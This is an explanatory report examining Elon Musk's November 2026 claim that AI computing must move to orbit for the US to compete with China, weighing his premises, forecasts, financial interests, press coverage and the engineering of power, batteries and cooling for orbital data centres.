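# Elon Musk's claim that AI computing must move to space for the US to compete with China

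## What Musk said to Ron Baron, and the units he used

On 6 November 2026 Elon Musk, the chief executive of the rocket company SpaceX, said that the United States can compete with China in AI only by moving its computing into orbit. Companies train and run AI models in data centres, buildings full of specialised chips that need a great deal of electricity. An orbital data centre would put these chips on solar-powered satellites, which would send the results to Earth. SpaceX plans to build and launch the satellites itself, as a network called Starmind.

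Musk was speaking to Ron Baron, an investor whose firm holds more than $20 billion of SpaceX shares.

### The conversation

Musk spoke to Baron at the 33rd Baron Investment Conference, which Baron's firm holds each year for its shareholders. Baron was at the Metropolitan Opera House in New York, and Musk joined by video link for about an hour, according to *Elon Musk touts data centers in space at Baron Investment Conference* (Rogers, 2026) in the trade publication InvestmentNews. *马斯克再抛惊人目标* (网易, 2026), a longer Chinese account that the portal NetEase took from the financial news service Wallstreetcn, puts the length at roughly seventy minutes. The organiser's own page, *33rd Annual Baron Investment Conference* (Baron Capital, 2026), gives the date as Friday 6 November. *Musk targets 3Q27 launch for Nvidia-powered space data centers* (Liang, 2026), in the Taiwanese trade paper DigiTimes,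 gives 7 November, probably because it was already Saturday in Taipei when the news arrived.

Most of what Musk said about space concerned electricity. He wants to add AI computing on a scale for which "there just isn't enough power on the ground". His remark about China was part of the same argument. According to RT en Español's *Musk revela qué necesita EE.UU. para competir con China en IA* (2026), he told Baron that he thought the only way to compete with China was to take intelligence into space. RT, the Russian state broadcaster, printed the sentence in Spanish and Russian translation, so its meaning is clearer than its exact wording. The Spanish editors added "artificial" in square brackets, which suggests that Musk said only "intelligence". Rogers quotes him using the word alone elsewhere in the talk, in the phrase "the cost of intelligence in space".

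RT en Español also reported what Musk meant by competing. The United States would put several hundred gigawatts to a terawatt of computing into space each year, and would then use AI to produce more wealth than China. (A terawatt is about twice the average US electricity demand.) He said this depended on China being unable to reach the same computing power in space. Going to orbit would therefore give the United States an advantage only as long as China could not follow, and the remark by itself gives no reason to think that China could not.

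Musk was therefore describing an economic contest. In the same conversation, according to 网易, he estimated that digital superintelligence would very quickly add 20% to 30% to the world economy, or about $25 trillion. On that view, the country with the most computing gets the largest share of the gain.

Musk had been making both parts of the argument for months before he presented space to Baron as a way to compete with China. In February 2026 he discussed why AI would move to space on Cheeky Pint, a podcast by the Stripe co-founder John Collison. Fortune (2026) reported his forecast there that SpaceX might launch more AI than the total of everything on Earth. In July he said that American limits on chip exports would not be enough to stop China's advance, according to RT en Español's *Musk advierte que China podría tomar la delantera en esta importante tecnología* (2026). In August he wrote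 on X that China was the strongest competitor of SpaceXAI, his AI business, according to IT之家's *全球首富马斯克：在 AI 领域，中国是迄今最强竞争对手* (2026).

### What SpaceX, Musk and Baron stand to gain

Until 2026 SpaceX was a launch company with a satellite internet service, Starlink. In February 2026 it merged with xAI, the company Musk founded to build the chatbot Grok, gaining AI models and large data centres on the ground. On 12 June it listed its shares on the Nasdaq, in what Musk called the largest initial public offering ever, according to the biography that accompanies *Elon Musk's full 2025 Q4 Tesla call remarks* (2026). Sataua (2026), in *Elon Musk says SpaceX data centers will crush competitors*, put SpaceX's spending on AI infrastructure at nearly $16 billion in the second quarter alone, about as much as its revenue for all of 2025.

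Musk runs SpaceX and owns part of it. If AI computing moved to orbit, the company would build the satellites, launch them and sell the computing. Hsiao (2026), in *Musk says SpaceX annual recurring revenue likely to top US$500 billion*, reported that he expected this level of revenue in December 2027. The figure is a yearly rate, calculated by scaling up the sales of a short period to twelve months. Musk told Baron he was fairly confident that the rate would be above $100 billion in December 2026, and he put the odds of it reaching $1 trillion by the end of 2027 at about 2%. He had raised the $1 trillion figure less than three weeks earlier on an earnings call, which Tiarsmith (2026) covered in *Elon Musk Says SpaceX Could Exit 2027 with Up to $1 Trillion*. Few readers would have inferred such low odds from that headline.

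Musk also has a financial interest in computing on the ground, which SpaceX rents out. He told Baron that an investment of about $35 billion there brings in about $50 billion a year from customers who use the machines until Grok needs them. SpaceX therefore gains from a shortage of computing whether new machines go into orbit or stay on the ground.

Baron has backed Musk for more than a decade. He founded Baron Capital in 1982 with $10 million from George Soros, and the firm became known for holding shares in growing companies for a very long time. In August 2026 he reviewed his record on a call with clients, which the Chinese technology site 钛媒体 transcribed in *不到2万亿美元的SpaceX还是“白菜价”？*. Baron met Musk when Tesla listed in 2010 and thought Tesla was unlikely to succeed. He changed his mind after visiting its Fremont factory in 2014, and over the next two years his firm invested $400 million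 in the company, on which he says it has made $6 billion to $8 billion.

The SpaceX position is bigger. Baron said his firm had invested about $3 billion since 2017, mainly by buying shares from employees when SpaceX let them sell, and that this holding was worth $25 billion in June. (The news site Teslarati puts these purchases lower, at $1.75 billion to $2 billion.) The firm bought another $1 billion of shares at the listing. By August the share price had fallen from about $200 to between $125 and $130, and Baron valued the holding at a little over $20 billion. He expects the shares to rise twenty- or thirtyfold in ten to fifteen years. *Ron Baron Bet $25 Billion on SpaceX* (South, 2026) reports that he has a total of $40 trillion in mind for the company.

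Baron told CNBC that about 25% of his own wealth was in SpaceX and another 35% in Baron funds, and that he did not expect to sell Tesla or SpaceX in his lifetime, Teslarati reported. Musk was a surprise speaker at the conference eleven years ago, when Tesla was already a large Baron holding, according to Fortune (2015). When Musk was buying Twitter, Baron called to offer him money, according to Smart investors' *Weekend Reading* (2025).

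Baron was therefore a friendly interviewer, with no reason to argue against space computing in the November conversation. On the August call, he had already told clients that SpaceX could build data centres in space within three years, and much more cheaply than on the ground.

### How the press reported it

Reporters emphasised different parts of the hour-long conversation. Rogers, writing for American financial advisers, led with public hostility to data centres, quoting Musk's remark that "the pitchfork level for data centers is pretty high". The rest of that report covers the case for solar power in orbit and the launch schedule, with Musk expecting the first Starmind satellites in the third quarter of 2027. The report doesn't mention China. Liang, in DigiTimes, led with the schedule, and Hsiao led with the revenue forecast.

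Russian state media led with China. RT на русском's *Маск заявил о необходимости перенести ИИ-мощности в космос для конкуренции с КНР* (2026) is a few sentences long and contains the China remark and a line on the efficient use of energy. *Маск предложил перенести ИИ в космос для конкуренции с Китаем* (Миронов, 2026), on the state broadcaster's site Vesti, added that the move would in time bring the United States an economic advantage. Neither included Musk's condition about China. RT en Español's report did and, unlike the other two, linked to the recording. All three reports came out within about seventeen minutes of each other on the morning of 7 November. The two Russian reports share most of their wording and probably come from a single agency item, so neither is strong independent confirmation of the other.

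The Chinese financial press wrote about companies and shares. Wallstreetcn's summary of the talk covers revenue, Musk's planned chip factory and Starlink at length, but leaves out the remark about China. 金融界's *马斯克要把算力“战场”搬到太空？* (2026) reported that on Monday 9 November, the first day of trading in China after the talk, the data firm Wind's index of Chinese space-computing shares rose more than 6% before closing a little over 2% up. Sunway Communication touched its daily limit of 20%. Shunho, which has a stake in the Chinese orbital computing start-up Orbital Chenguang, rose to its own limit and stayed there.

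金融界 credited Musk with setting off the rise, but its article also points to another cause, the Democrats winning both houses of Congress three days before the talk. Investors expected this to bring stricter rules for data centres on American soil, which would make orbit more attractive regardless of what Musk said. About two-thirds of the day's gain was gone by the close. In January, Shunho had told investors that data centres in space might need five to ten years to begin competing with those on the ground.

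### Gigawatts, and gigawatts per year

Musk measures AI in watts, and several reports of the talk got the units wrong. A watt is a unit of power, the rate at which something uses energy. Energy is power multiplied by time, so a 10-watt bulb that burns for 100 hours uses 1,000 watt-hours, or one kilowatt-hour, the unit on an electricity bill. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, and a terawatt (TW) is 1,000 GW. Fortune has described 100 GW as about enough to light 10 billion LED bulbs at once. The United States uses slightly more than 500 GW of electricity on average, or about 4,400 terawatt-hours over the 8,760 hours of a year.

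Companies state the size of a data centre in watts because a site must secure power before it can run any chips. A count of chips would also go out of date quickly, since each generation does more than the last. But watts measure the power that computers use, which is a poor guide to how much computing they do. A gigawatt of chips from 2029 should do far more work than a gigawatt from 2026. Baron assumes that satellites will perform ten times better with each new generation, about every five years.

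Musk uses "200 gigawatt per year" to mean the total power that the computers installed in a year will draw. If SpaceX reached this pace and kept to it, there would be 200 GW of AI computers in orbit after one year, 400 GW after two, and 600 GW after three, which is more than the average US electricity use of 500 GW. Musk told Baron that building at the same pace on the ground would mean enlarging the American grid by 40% every year, because each year's 200 GW is 40% of that 500 GW.

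Baron assumes that a satellite lasts five years. At 200 GW per year, the fleet would level off at 1,000 GW, or one terawatt, because the sixth year's launches would only replace the first year's satellites.

RT en Español lost this distinction when it described systems able to generate between several hundred gigawatts and a terawatt "al año" (per year). A watt is already a rate, so the energy a power plant generates over a year is measured in gigawatt-hours, not gigawatts. The error makes Musk's proposal look much smaller than it is, because a reader would take a terawatt, twice American consumption, for the final size of the system, when Musk was talking about adding that much every year.

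The machine-assisted translation in Wallstreetcn's account has a different error. In it, Musk says that 100 GW of new computing a year would bring in a trillion dollars a year even if each gigawatt were worth only $10. A hundred gigawatts at $10 each is $1,000. He must have meant $10 per watt, which does give a trillion dollars. He added that annual income would grow by another trillion each year because satellites do not evaporate. But if they last five years, as Baron assumed, annual income at that price would stop rising at $5 trillion.

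In the talk, Musk said he expects all the AI chips produced worldwide in 2027 to draw between 35 and 45 GW. To install 200 GW in a year, SpaceX alone would need roughly four to six times the world's 2027 output.

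## Musk's argument for moving AI into space

Musk put this argument together over a year of talks and interviews. At its strongest it has six premises:

1. The country with more compute, the processing capacity used to train and run AI models, gets more work out of AI and so becomes richer.
2. Compute needs electricity, and chipmakers are raising their output much faster than power companies are raising theirs.
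3. China's electricity supply is growing fast, while America's barely grows.
4. The United States cannot power 200 GW of new AI computers a year on the ground.
5. It can power them in orbit, once SpaceX's reusable rocket Starship makes launches cheap.
6. China will not match this in orbit.

Musk concludes that the United States can compete with China only by moving AI computing to space. The first four premises support the claim that the move is necessary, and the last two support the claim that it would work.

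### Why Musk thinks the ground is too slow

Musk's argument starts with electrical power, which he called the limiting factor for AI at the Davos meeting in January 2026. He said that the output of AI chips was growing exponentially while electricity supply grew by "4 percent a year, max", according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. Four percent of average American use is 20 GW, a tenth of what he wants to add each year. He thought that by late 2026 chipmakers might be producing more chips than anyone could turn on.

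He made an exception for China, which he said was installing more than 1,000 GW of solar panels a year. He probably confused the yearly figure with China's total solar capacity, which only passed 1,000 GW in 2025. His general point doesn't depend on that number. In September he told the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV that China was generating more electricity than the United States, Europe and India combined, and that its output was still rising sharply.

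Musk made the argument most fully in the February interview on Cheeky Pint with John Collison and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Collison asked why AI companies couldn't simply build their own power plants next to their data centres. Musk replied that xAI had done this, but that the equipment was hard to get. He said turbine makers were sold out through 2030 because only three companies in the world cast the blades and vanes. A company that wants to use the public grid instead has to wait a year while the utility studies the connection.

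Musk also described how xAI got a gigawatt running for its Memphis data centre. The company connected many turbines, had trouble with permits in Tennessee, and built the plant a few miles away in Mississippi. He told Baron that the job took about a year instead of the usual five, 网易 reported. The example also supports his critics, because it shows that a determined company can build quickly on the ground. But adding 200 GW a year would require nearly 200 plants of that size annually, from suppliers who had already sold their turbines.

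### What 40% of the grid means

Musk's 40% a year is a percentage of today's average American power use, so the same amount is added each year. After five years at that pace, the United States would have 1,000 GW more than it has now, bringing the total to three times its present supply.

Comparing 200 GW with an average is debatable. Musk said on Cheeky Pint that American power plants can produce more than 1,000 GW at peak, and that about 500 GW of this is available at night. 200 GW is 20% of that peak. He used the spare capacity to argue that electricity isn't a problem for Tesla's robots and cars, since they can charge while people sleep. But data centres run day and night, so a new one also adds to peak demand. Unless it can shut down or use batteries at peak times, someone has to build new power plants for it.

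Other details in the same interview suggest that 40% may be too low. Musk said that a ground data centre needs up to 40% more power for cooling on the hottest days, and another 20% to 25% in reserve to cover generators that are down for servicing. He multiplies these together, so if the 200 GW refers to the computers alone, the power plants would need a capacity of 336 to 350 GW. His rule of thumb was one gigawatt of generation for 330,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or about 3 kilowatts per chip with everything included.

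The arithmetic is correct, and nobody in these interviews disputed that 200 GW a year would overwhelm the current American grid, but there is disagreement over whether anyone needs that much.

### What the computing would earn

Musk gave $10 per watt as an example of a low price. At that price, every 100 GW in orbit would bring in $1 trillion a year. At $50 per watt, the same satellites would bring in $5 trillion a year, a figure he also mentioned, according to 网易.

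The higher price may be close to what SpaceX gets today. Its rented machines on the ground earn about $50 billion a year. Musk did not tell Baron how much power they draw, but if they draw about a gigawatt, the output of the Memphis plant, customers are paying about $50 per watt. In that case, his $10 figure allows for an 80% fall in price, which is more cautious than his usual forecasts.

The price of $10 per watt a year looks less cautious at the scale Musk has in mind. With a terawatt of launches a year and satellites that last five years, the fleet would reach five terawatts and earn $50 trillion a year at that price. That is twice the $25 trillion that he expects superintelligence to add to the world economy. Customers would not pay more than the total gain, so the price could be at most $5 per watt, and it would have to be lower for them to keep any of the benefit. The $10 price is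 easier to believe at 200 GW of launches a year, because the fleet would then reach one terawatt and earn $10 trillion a year, or 40% of the gain.

These figures are all revenue, before the costs of satellites and launches. For comparison, the venture capitalist Shaun Maguire of Sequoia Capital has forecast that SpaceX's revenue will rise from $51.5 billion in 2026 to $731 billion in 2028. 界面's *马斯克：预计2028年底太空AI算力新增规模将超过地面* (2026) reported the forecast with a warning about supply chains and policy. Musk commented that outsiders might be seriously underestimating how efficiently the company uses capital.

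### Whether space is the only way

Musk's claim that space is the only way to compete follows if the United States needs hundreds of gigawatts of new AI a year, a target he set himself. He expects the world to make 35 to 45 GW of AI chips in 2027, which is far below that target. If American companies bought all of those chips and ran them in the United States, the chips would add 7% to 9% to average American electricity use. This is about double the growth that he called the maximum at Davos, so it would be hard to do, but it is far less than 40%.

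The gap could close within a few years. If chip production doubled annually from 40 GW in 2027, it would reach 160 GW in 2029 and pass 200 GW in 2030. But Musk doesn't expect the existing chipmakers to grow nearly that fast. He said on Cheeky Pint that TSMC or Samsung takes five years to bring a new factory to high-volume production, which is one reason he wants to build his own, called Terafab. Until someone builds such factories, there won't be 200 GW of new chips a year to power, either on the ground or in space. The shortage would limit China too, so the United States would not need to add 200 GW a year to keep up.

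Musk has also said that the United States has room for the power plants. He told the Davos audience that a square of solar panels 100 miles on each side could generate all the electricity the country uses, and he blamed tariffs on Chinese panels for the lack of progress. Patel made a similar point in February, saying that a terawatt of steady solar power would take up about 1% of American land. Musk told him to try getting the permits. When Patel then called space "really a regulatory play", Musk answered that scaling on the ground was harder than scaling in space.

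Musk conceded later in the conversation that solar on the ground was a good way to expand, given time to find land, permits, panels and batteries. Congress and the president could lower the tariffs, and federal and state governments could speed up the permits. Musk is probably right that they would be slow, but a prediction about American politics supports the word "only" much less than a physical limit would.

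SpaceX and Tesla are each working towards making 100 GW of solar panels a year, which Musk said at Davos he thought would take about three years. He estimates a panel's steady output on the ground by dividing its rated power by four or five. By that rule, each year's production from the two companies would supply 40 to 50 GW of continuous power, with batteries for the night. That is roughly enough to run all the AI chips he expects the world to make in 2027. He would rather launch many of the panels, because he says a panel produces five times as much energy in orbit.

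### What the critics reject

Masayoshi Son, the chief executive of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, disagrees that computing in orbit would be cheaper. Fortune (2026) reported that he said in June that the cost of launching and maintaining the equipment would cancel out the savings from free sunlight, and that communication delays would also be a problem. He wants to build more data centres on Earth immediately. Son has as large a financial stake in the question as Musk does, because SoftBank is a main backer of Stargate, an OpenAI-led plan to spend $500 billion on AI infrastructure in the United States. SoftBank initially committed $19 billion to the plan.

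Patel opened the February interview with a related objection. He said energy makes up only 10% to 15% of the total cost of a data centre, and most of the rest is chips, which are harder to repair in orbit. Even free electricity would therefore save little. Musk replied that he was concerned about whether companies could get the electricity at all. This is a good answer, since a chip without power earns nothing, but it makes his argument depend more on the claim that Earth can't supply enough electricity for data centres. Without a shortage, he would have to show that data centres in space cost less.

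The timing is a separate point of disagreement. *Elon Musk is pushing to build data centers in space* (Goldman, 2026), a Fortune article, reported that orbital data centres would not solve AI's power problems any time soon. Musk could still be right about the 2030s. But if the shortage arrives at the end of 2026, as he forecast, the satellites that SpaceX expects to launch in volume from 2028 will not relieve it for at least a year.

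In September 2026, Musk gave a different account of what decides the contest. He said on *Verdict with Ted Cruz*, the Republican senator's podcast, that whoever controls the factories that make AI chips will win the race. Nearly all the advanced ones are in Taiwan, he said, and a Chinese invasion would cut the world off from them. The News International's *Elon Musk says one factor could decide who wins AI race* (2026) took him to mean that only the number of chip factories mattered. Eight weeks later, he told Baron that the only way to compete was to go to space.

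The two statements can be partly reconciled. Musk had said on Cheeky Pint that power is the limit until SpaceX can put computers into orbit, and that chips are the limit afterwards. On this view, the United States needs both rockets and factories, so neither is the only way to compete.

Musk's praise for Chinese AI raises a doubt about his premise that more compute means more AI. He told CCTV that Chinese models were excellent considering how little compute their makers had, and that their performance per unit of compute was close to the best in the world. More compute would still help these companies, but if China gets more out of each gigawatt, the United States cannot measure its lead in gigawatts alone.

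### Whether China could follow

Antonio Gracias, one of SpaceX's earliest investors, argued at a defence conference in Pennsylvania in July 2026 that China can't match the company in orbit, at least for a long time (Luciew, 2026, *China's SpaceX moment?*). He said SpaceX first landed a reusable rocket, the Falcon 9, in 2015, and China took 11 years to catch up. He expects China to need a lot longer to match Starship because it is much harder to copy.

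Gracias is arguing from a single case, and he profits if investors believe him. For part of those 11 years, most of the industry did not yet recognize that reusable rockets would be profitable. Chinese engineers now know that they are, and they can watch Starship fly.

Musk was less confident than Gracias when he spoke to a Chinese audience. He told CCTV that full and rapid reuse was the most important breakthrough in launching rockets, that he believed other countries would eventually master it, and that China certainly could. He gave no date, so China might still be many years behind. But if China does master reuse, the American advantage he described to Baron would be temporary, and its value would depend on how much SpaceX could launch before China caught up.

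### How the forecasts changed in a year

Musk discussed the same idea with the same host at Baron's conference in November 2025. He said that SpaceX saw "a path" to launching 100 GW of solar-powered AI satellites a year, and that this would be the cheapest way to run AI at very large scale. According to The Singju Post's transcript, he compared this with average US electricity use, which he put at 460 GW. He set no date and did not connect the plan with China.

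Musk gave dates in January, when he said at Davos that orbit would be the cheapest place to put AI within two years, "three at the latest". In February he told Patel and Collison that it would take 36 months or less, perhaps 30. His earliest date therefore moved from January to August 2028, while his latest stayed at the beginning of 2029.

Musk also linked space to China in February. "In the absence of breakthrough innovations in the US, China will utterly dominate," he said, referring to manufacturing as well as AI. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, a commentary by thezvi, says that, in his view, China wins otherwise. The breakthrough he was discussing was humanoid robots, which he thought could make up for the US having a quarter of China's population. He mentioned space because the robots would help build the infrastructure for it.

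In July Musk said there was a "good chance" that Chinese AI firms would lead at some point, citing China's electricity supply and its ability to make robots. The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* described him as much less worried about this than the heads of other AI companies. Three and a half months later he presented moving AI computing into orbit as America's only hope of competing with China.

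Musk made his last forecast before the Baron talk in a post on X on 31 October. According to IT之家's *全球首富马斯克预言：2029 年太空 AI 算力将远超地面算力* (2026), he wrote that the computing power added in orbit each month would overtake the amount added on the ground in 2028 and be far ahead in 2029. 界面 reported him as saying only that the crossover might happen, at the end of 2028.

| Occasion | AI in orbit | Date | What he said about China |
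|---|---|---|---|
| Baron conference, November 2025 | 100 GW a year | None | Nothing in connection with the plan |
| Davos, January 2026 | Cheapest place for AI | January 2028 to January 2029 | Its power supply is growing tremendously |
| Cheeky Pint, February 2026 | Cheapest place for AI | August 2028 to February 2029 | It will dominate unless the US makes breakthroughs |
| Same interview | 100 GW a year | 2029 or 2030 | |
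| Same interview | A few hundred GW a year | Early 2031 | |
| Post on X, October 2026 | Monthly additions pass the ground's | End of 2028 | Nothing reported |
| Baron conference, November 2026 | 200 GW to 1 TW a year | "Very, very large volume" in 2029 | Space is the only way to compete with it |

Musk's dates have hardly changed, but his yearly figure rose from 100 GW in the first Baron talk to between 200 GW and a terawatt in the second. Between the talks, SpaceX launched test satellites with Nvidia and Google chips, and Rogers reported that Musk told Baron they were working fine to the best of his knowledge. Chips that work in orbit support the design, but they are not a reason to double the number of satellites.

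Musk's October forecast uses an easier measure than his February one, though it sounds like an acceleration. In February he predicted that within five years SpaceX would launch more AI each year than the total running on Earth. Ma (2026), in *Musk predicts more AI capacity will be in orbit than on earth*, covered this as a forecast for total capacity. The October post compares only the new machines in each place, so more could be added in orbit than on Earth in a given month while orbit still held a small fraction of the world's AI.

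Even this easier test would be hard to meet. If the world makes no more AI chips in 2028 than the 35 to 45 GW Musk expects in 2027, more than half of them would still have to go into orbit, or at least 1.5 to 1.9 GW a month. The first Starmind design carries about 120 kilowatts of computing, so SpaceX would have to launch 12,000 to 16,000 satellites every month. About 11,000 Starlink satellites are in orbit today, after more than seven years of launches. Larger satellites would reduce the number needed, while growth in chip production would raise it. On Musk's schedule, SpaceX would have to reach this rate about 15 to 18 months after launching its first Starmind satellite.

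The dates for his big forecasts have not arrived yet, so his record on smaller ones is the best guide available. In November 2025 he told Baron that Grok 5 would arrive in the first quarter of 2026 and would be the smartest AI in the world by a significant margin, though he added that he might be wrong. The new model he discussed with CCTV in September 2026 was still Grok 4.7, which he said was not as good as the latest model from the AI company Anthropic. He now hopes to catch up with the leaders in 2027. He also told CCTV that he hoped to recover a Starship by the end of October, but by the time he spoke to Baron again, the attempt had slipped to 13 November.

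For a plan that runs to 2029, a two-week delay is minor, but a delay of a year or more would be significant. Musk's forecast that chips would pile up for lack of electricity has the nearest deadline, the end of December 2026.

### Cooperation with China on AI safety

Musk gave an interview to CCTV on 23 September, six weeks before the Baron talk. He praised the Chinese leadership, Tesla's Shanghai factory and Chinese AI. The interviewer asked about his recent remarks to a meeting of G20 ministers, where he had warned that the world was short of computing and electricity and said that China was better at building power infrastructure. Musk replied that he had only stated the facts. He said that if the Chinese used as much electricity per person as Americans do, China would use three or four times as much as the United States.

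The interviewer also asked what the United States and China should agree on about AI safety. Musk suggested a working group to study how to regulate AI. He said that regulation by either country alone would not be enough, and that they would have to work out how to apply rules fairly to AI from every country. He considered the United States and China the two countries that mattered most.

He had been more specific in July, when he told The Economist that the leading AI companies, including Chinese ones, should have a week or two to inspect each other's newest models before release, and should report any dangers to both Washington and Beijing. "The competitors can keep each other honest," he said. He also opposed a proposal by some Trump administration officials to ban American companies from using Chinese models, because he doubted it would do much to stop China from winning.

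Musk has a commercial reason to be polite on Chinese television, because Tesla makes and sells cars in China. He also has a commercial reason to promote orbital computing to SpaceX shareholders. The two messages are still compatible, because governments can compete over who earns more from AI while agreeing on how to test it. However, companies in a close race may be reluctant to show rivals an unreleased model.

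Musk told CCTV that the most important thing for the US and China to do together in space was to coordinate their satellites' orbits to avoid collisions. His own plans would make this coordination more urgent. According to IT之家, SpaceX has applied to operate up to a million data-centre satellites at altitudes of 500 to 2,000 kilometres.

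## How a computer in orbit gets power and sheds heat

A chip needs as much electricity for a calculation in orbit as it does on Earth, but solar panels produce more electricity in orbit because they get stronger sunlight for more hours. Russian reports of the Baron talk included a line about AI using energy more efficiently in space, which is wrong if taken literally.

Satellites don't clearly waste less electricity either. American data centres use 9% to 40% more power than their computers draw, mostly for cooling, according to *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025), which introduced Google's orbital computing project, Suncatcher. *Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026), a Jet Propulsion Laboratory study, allows an extra 25% for a satellite's pumps, power converters, laser terminals and the equipment that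 keeps it pointing the right way.

### How much more sunlight a panel gets

Sunlight delivers about 1,361 watts to each square metre facing the sun above the atmosphere, compared with about 1,000 watts on the ground at noon under a clear sky. The figure above the atmosphere is 36% higher, close to the "30% more solar power" that Musk mentioned to Baron, as Rogers reported.

Most of the gain comes from avoiding night, clouds and low winter sun. By Musk's rule of dividing a panel's rated power by four or five, a panel on the ground averages the equivalent of 200 to 250 watts of sunlight per square metre. A satellite in a good orbit is in sunlight about 96% of the time, so it averages about 1,310 watts. That is 5.2 to 6.5 times as much, so Musk's claim of five times is reasonable. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite a gain of up to eight times over a panel at middle latitudes, which would be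 right for a cloudier place where a panel averages about 16% of its rating. A company on the ground can match one panel in orbit by installing five or six panels, plus batteries for the night.

### Shadow and batteries

Satellites in low orbit circle the Earth every 90 to 110 minutes, and most spend up to 35 minutes of each orbit in its shadow. A dawn-dusk orbit avoids most of the shadow by following the line between day and night. The Earth bulges at the equator, and the pull of the bulge slowly turns the plane of the orbit. At the right height and tilt, the plane turns exactly once a year, so it keeps facing the sun.

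The match is imperfect because the Earth's axis is tilted. Over the year the sun moves up to 23 degrees north and south of the equator, and around one of the solstices a low satellite passes through the Earth's shadow on every orbit. Cooper and Nikas (2026) calculated in *Eclipse-minimising sun-synchronous orbits in a mean-Sun rotating frame* that a satellite at 650 kilometres, the height in Google's design, passes through shadow on 87 days a year and is in sunlight 96.2% of the time. From about 1,400 kilometres up, a well-chosen orbit avoids full shadow all year. For three solar observatories already in dawn-dusk orbits, the calculated shadow seasons match the published ones to within a few days.

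钛媒体's *贵3倍也要上天，国际巨头押注太空算力到底在赌什么？*, a December 2026 article labeled as AI-generated, cites a much lower estimate from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which is that satellites in low orbit get sunlight only about 60% of the time. It adds that even sun-synchronous orbits, whose planes keep a constant angle to the sun, can have 35 minutes of shadow. Both figures are roughly right for an orbit that passes over the noon and midnight sides of the Earth, but not for a dawn-dusk orbit.

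SpaceX has applied to use sun-synchronous orbits, which are good for solar power, and orbits tilted 30 degrees to the equator, which are worse. Cooper and Nikas find that satellites in the tilted orbits would be in sunlight only 64% to 77% of the time. Panels in those orbits would still collect about 3.5 to 5 times as much energy as panels on the ground.

Musk told Baron that a satellite needs only "a very tiny battery pack" because there is no night to last through. The battery must be large enough to power the satellite through its longest period in shadow. Turyshev assumes that operators use only 80% of a battery's charge to extend its life, and that it loses 20% of its capacity by the end of its life. The table applies both assumptions to the first Starmind design's 120 kilowatts and uses sunlight and shadow figures from Cooper and Nikas.

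| Orbit | Time in sunlight | Longest shadow | Battery needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 550 km, noon-midnight | 62.8% | 35.6 minutes | 111 kWh |
| 650 km, dawn-dusk | 96.2% | 19.7 minutes | 62 kWh |
| 800 km, dawn-dusk | 97.3% | 16.9 minutes | 53 kWh |
| 1,200 km, dawn-dusk | 99.4% | 8.7 minutes | 27 kWh |
| 1,400 km and above, dawn-dusk | 100% | None | None for shadow |

At 650 kilometres the battery is still more than half the size of the one in the worst orbit, and with the cells in Turyshev's survey it would weigh between 230 and 410 kilograms. Musk is right that the battery can be tiny if the satellite flies higher or stops computing in the shadow. Stopping would lose less than 4% of its working time in a year, compared with 37% in the noon-midnight orbit. Keeping the computers running in the noon-midnight orbit would take nearly 60% more solar panels than in the dawn-dusk orbit, because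 the panels also have to charge the battery.

### Getting rid of heat

Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat. On the ground, air or water carries it away. In a vacuum a satellite can lose heat only as infrared light, from panels called radiators. The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the amount:

P = ε × σ × A × T⁴

Here P is the heat given off in watts, A is the area of the radiating surface in square metres and T is its temperature in kelvin. The constant σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸, and ε is the emissivity, which measures how well the surface radiates heat compared with a perfect emitter.

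A radiator at 60 °C (333 kelvin) with an emissivity of 0.9 gives off about 627 watts per square metre of surface. A flat panel that radiates from both faces therefore gives off about 1,255 watts per square metre of panel, so it needs just under 96 square metres to shed 120 kilowatts.

A real radiator has to be larger because it also absorbs heat. Engineers can turn it edge-on to the sun, but it still receives warmth from the Earth and sunlight reflected off clouds. Turyshev's main case assumes 150 watts absorbed per square metre. If both faces of the panel in the example absorbed that much, it would need to be 126 square metres. Pumps and other equipment also produce heat, and adding Turyshev's 25% for them brings the total to 157 square metres. That is still smaller than a tennis court and a fraction of the area the solar panels need. In Turyshev's design for a one-megawatt satellite, the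 solar panels cover 5,640 square metres and the radiators 2,500.

The International Space Station's radiators show why people worry about weight. According to 钛媒体, the six radiators weigh more than six tonnes and shed about 70 kilowatts, or at least 86 kilograms per kilowatt. Turyshev assumes 10 kilograms per kilowatt. Part of the difference is due to temperature, because the station has to keep its crew and equipment near room temperature, and a surface at 20 °C gives off 40% less heat than one at 60 °C. The rest would have to come from lighter construction. Small debris will eventually puncture large radiators, so designers have to divide the cooling system into sections they can shut off separately, which adds weight.

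Running a radiator hotter is the most powerful way to shrink it, because the heat it gives off rises with the fourth power of its temperature. Musk wrote on X in January 2026 that AI chips are designed to run at 370 kelvin, or 97 °C. In *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*, van Berkel (2026) used that temperature for a simple estimate and concluded that cooling 100 kilowatts without active refrigeration looked plausible. But heat flows only from hot to cold, so the radiator must be cooler than the chip. Turyshev warns that even a radiator at 77 °C leaves little room for the temperature drops between the chip and the radiator.

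In a SpaceX video of June 2026, translated into Chinese in 智东西's *史上最大IPO前夜，马斯克把自己的太空算力蓝图公开了* (2026), Musk gave a target of 1,400 watts per square metre for a two-sided radiator standing edge-on to the sun. With an emissivity of 0.9, the radiator would run at about 69 °C if it absorbed no heat, or 86 °C if each face absorbed Turyshev's 150 watts per square metre. At 86 °C, it would be only 11 degrees cooler than a chip at Musk's 97 °C. Moving that much heat across such a small difference would be difficult, so the target probably depends on keeping absorbed heat low.

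Other engineers want to change the satellite or the chip. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes spreading the chips across the solar panels, so that the heat doesn't travel far to reach a radiator. *Space-CIM* (2026) proposes working within the limits on cooling by using chips that compute inside their memory.

### Radiation damage and wrong answers

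Fast protons and other particles build up electric charge in a chip's insulating layers, which wears the chip out over years. A single particle can also flip a bit, changing a 0 to a 1, and corrupt a calculation. Chipmakers sell versions hardened against radiation, but van Berkel notes that these are expensive, slower and several generations behind.

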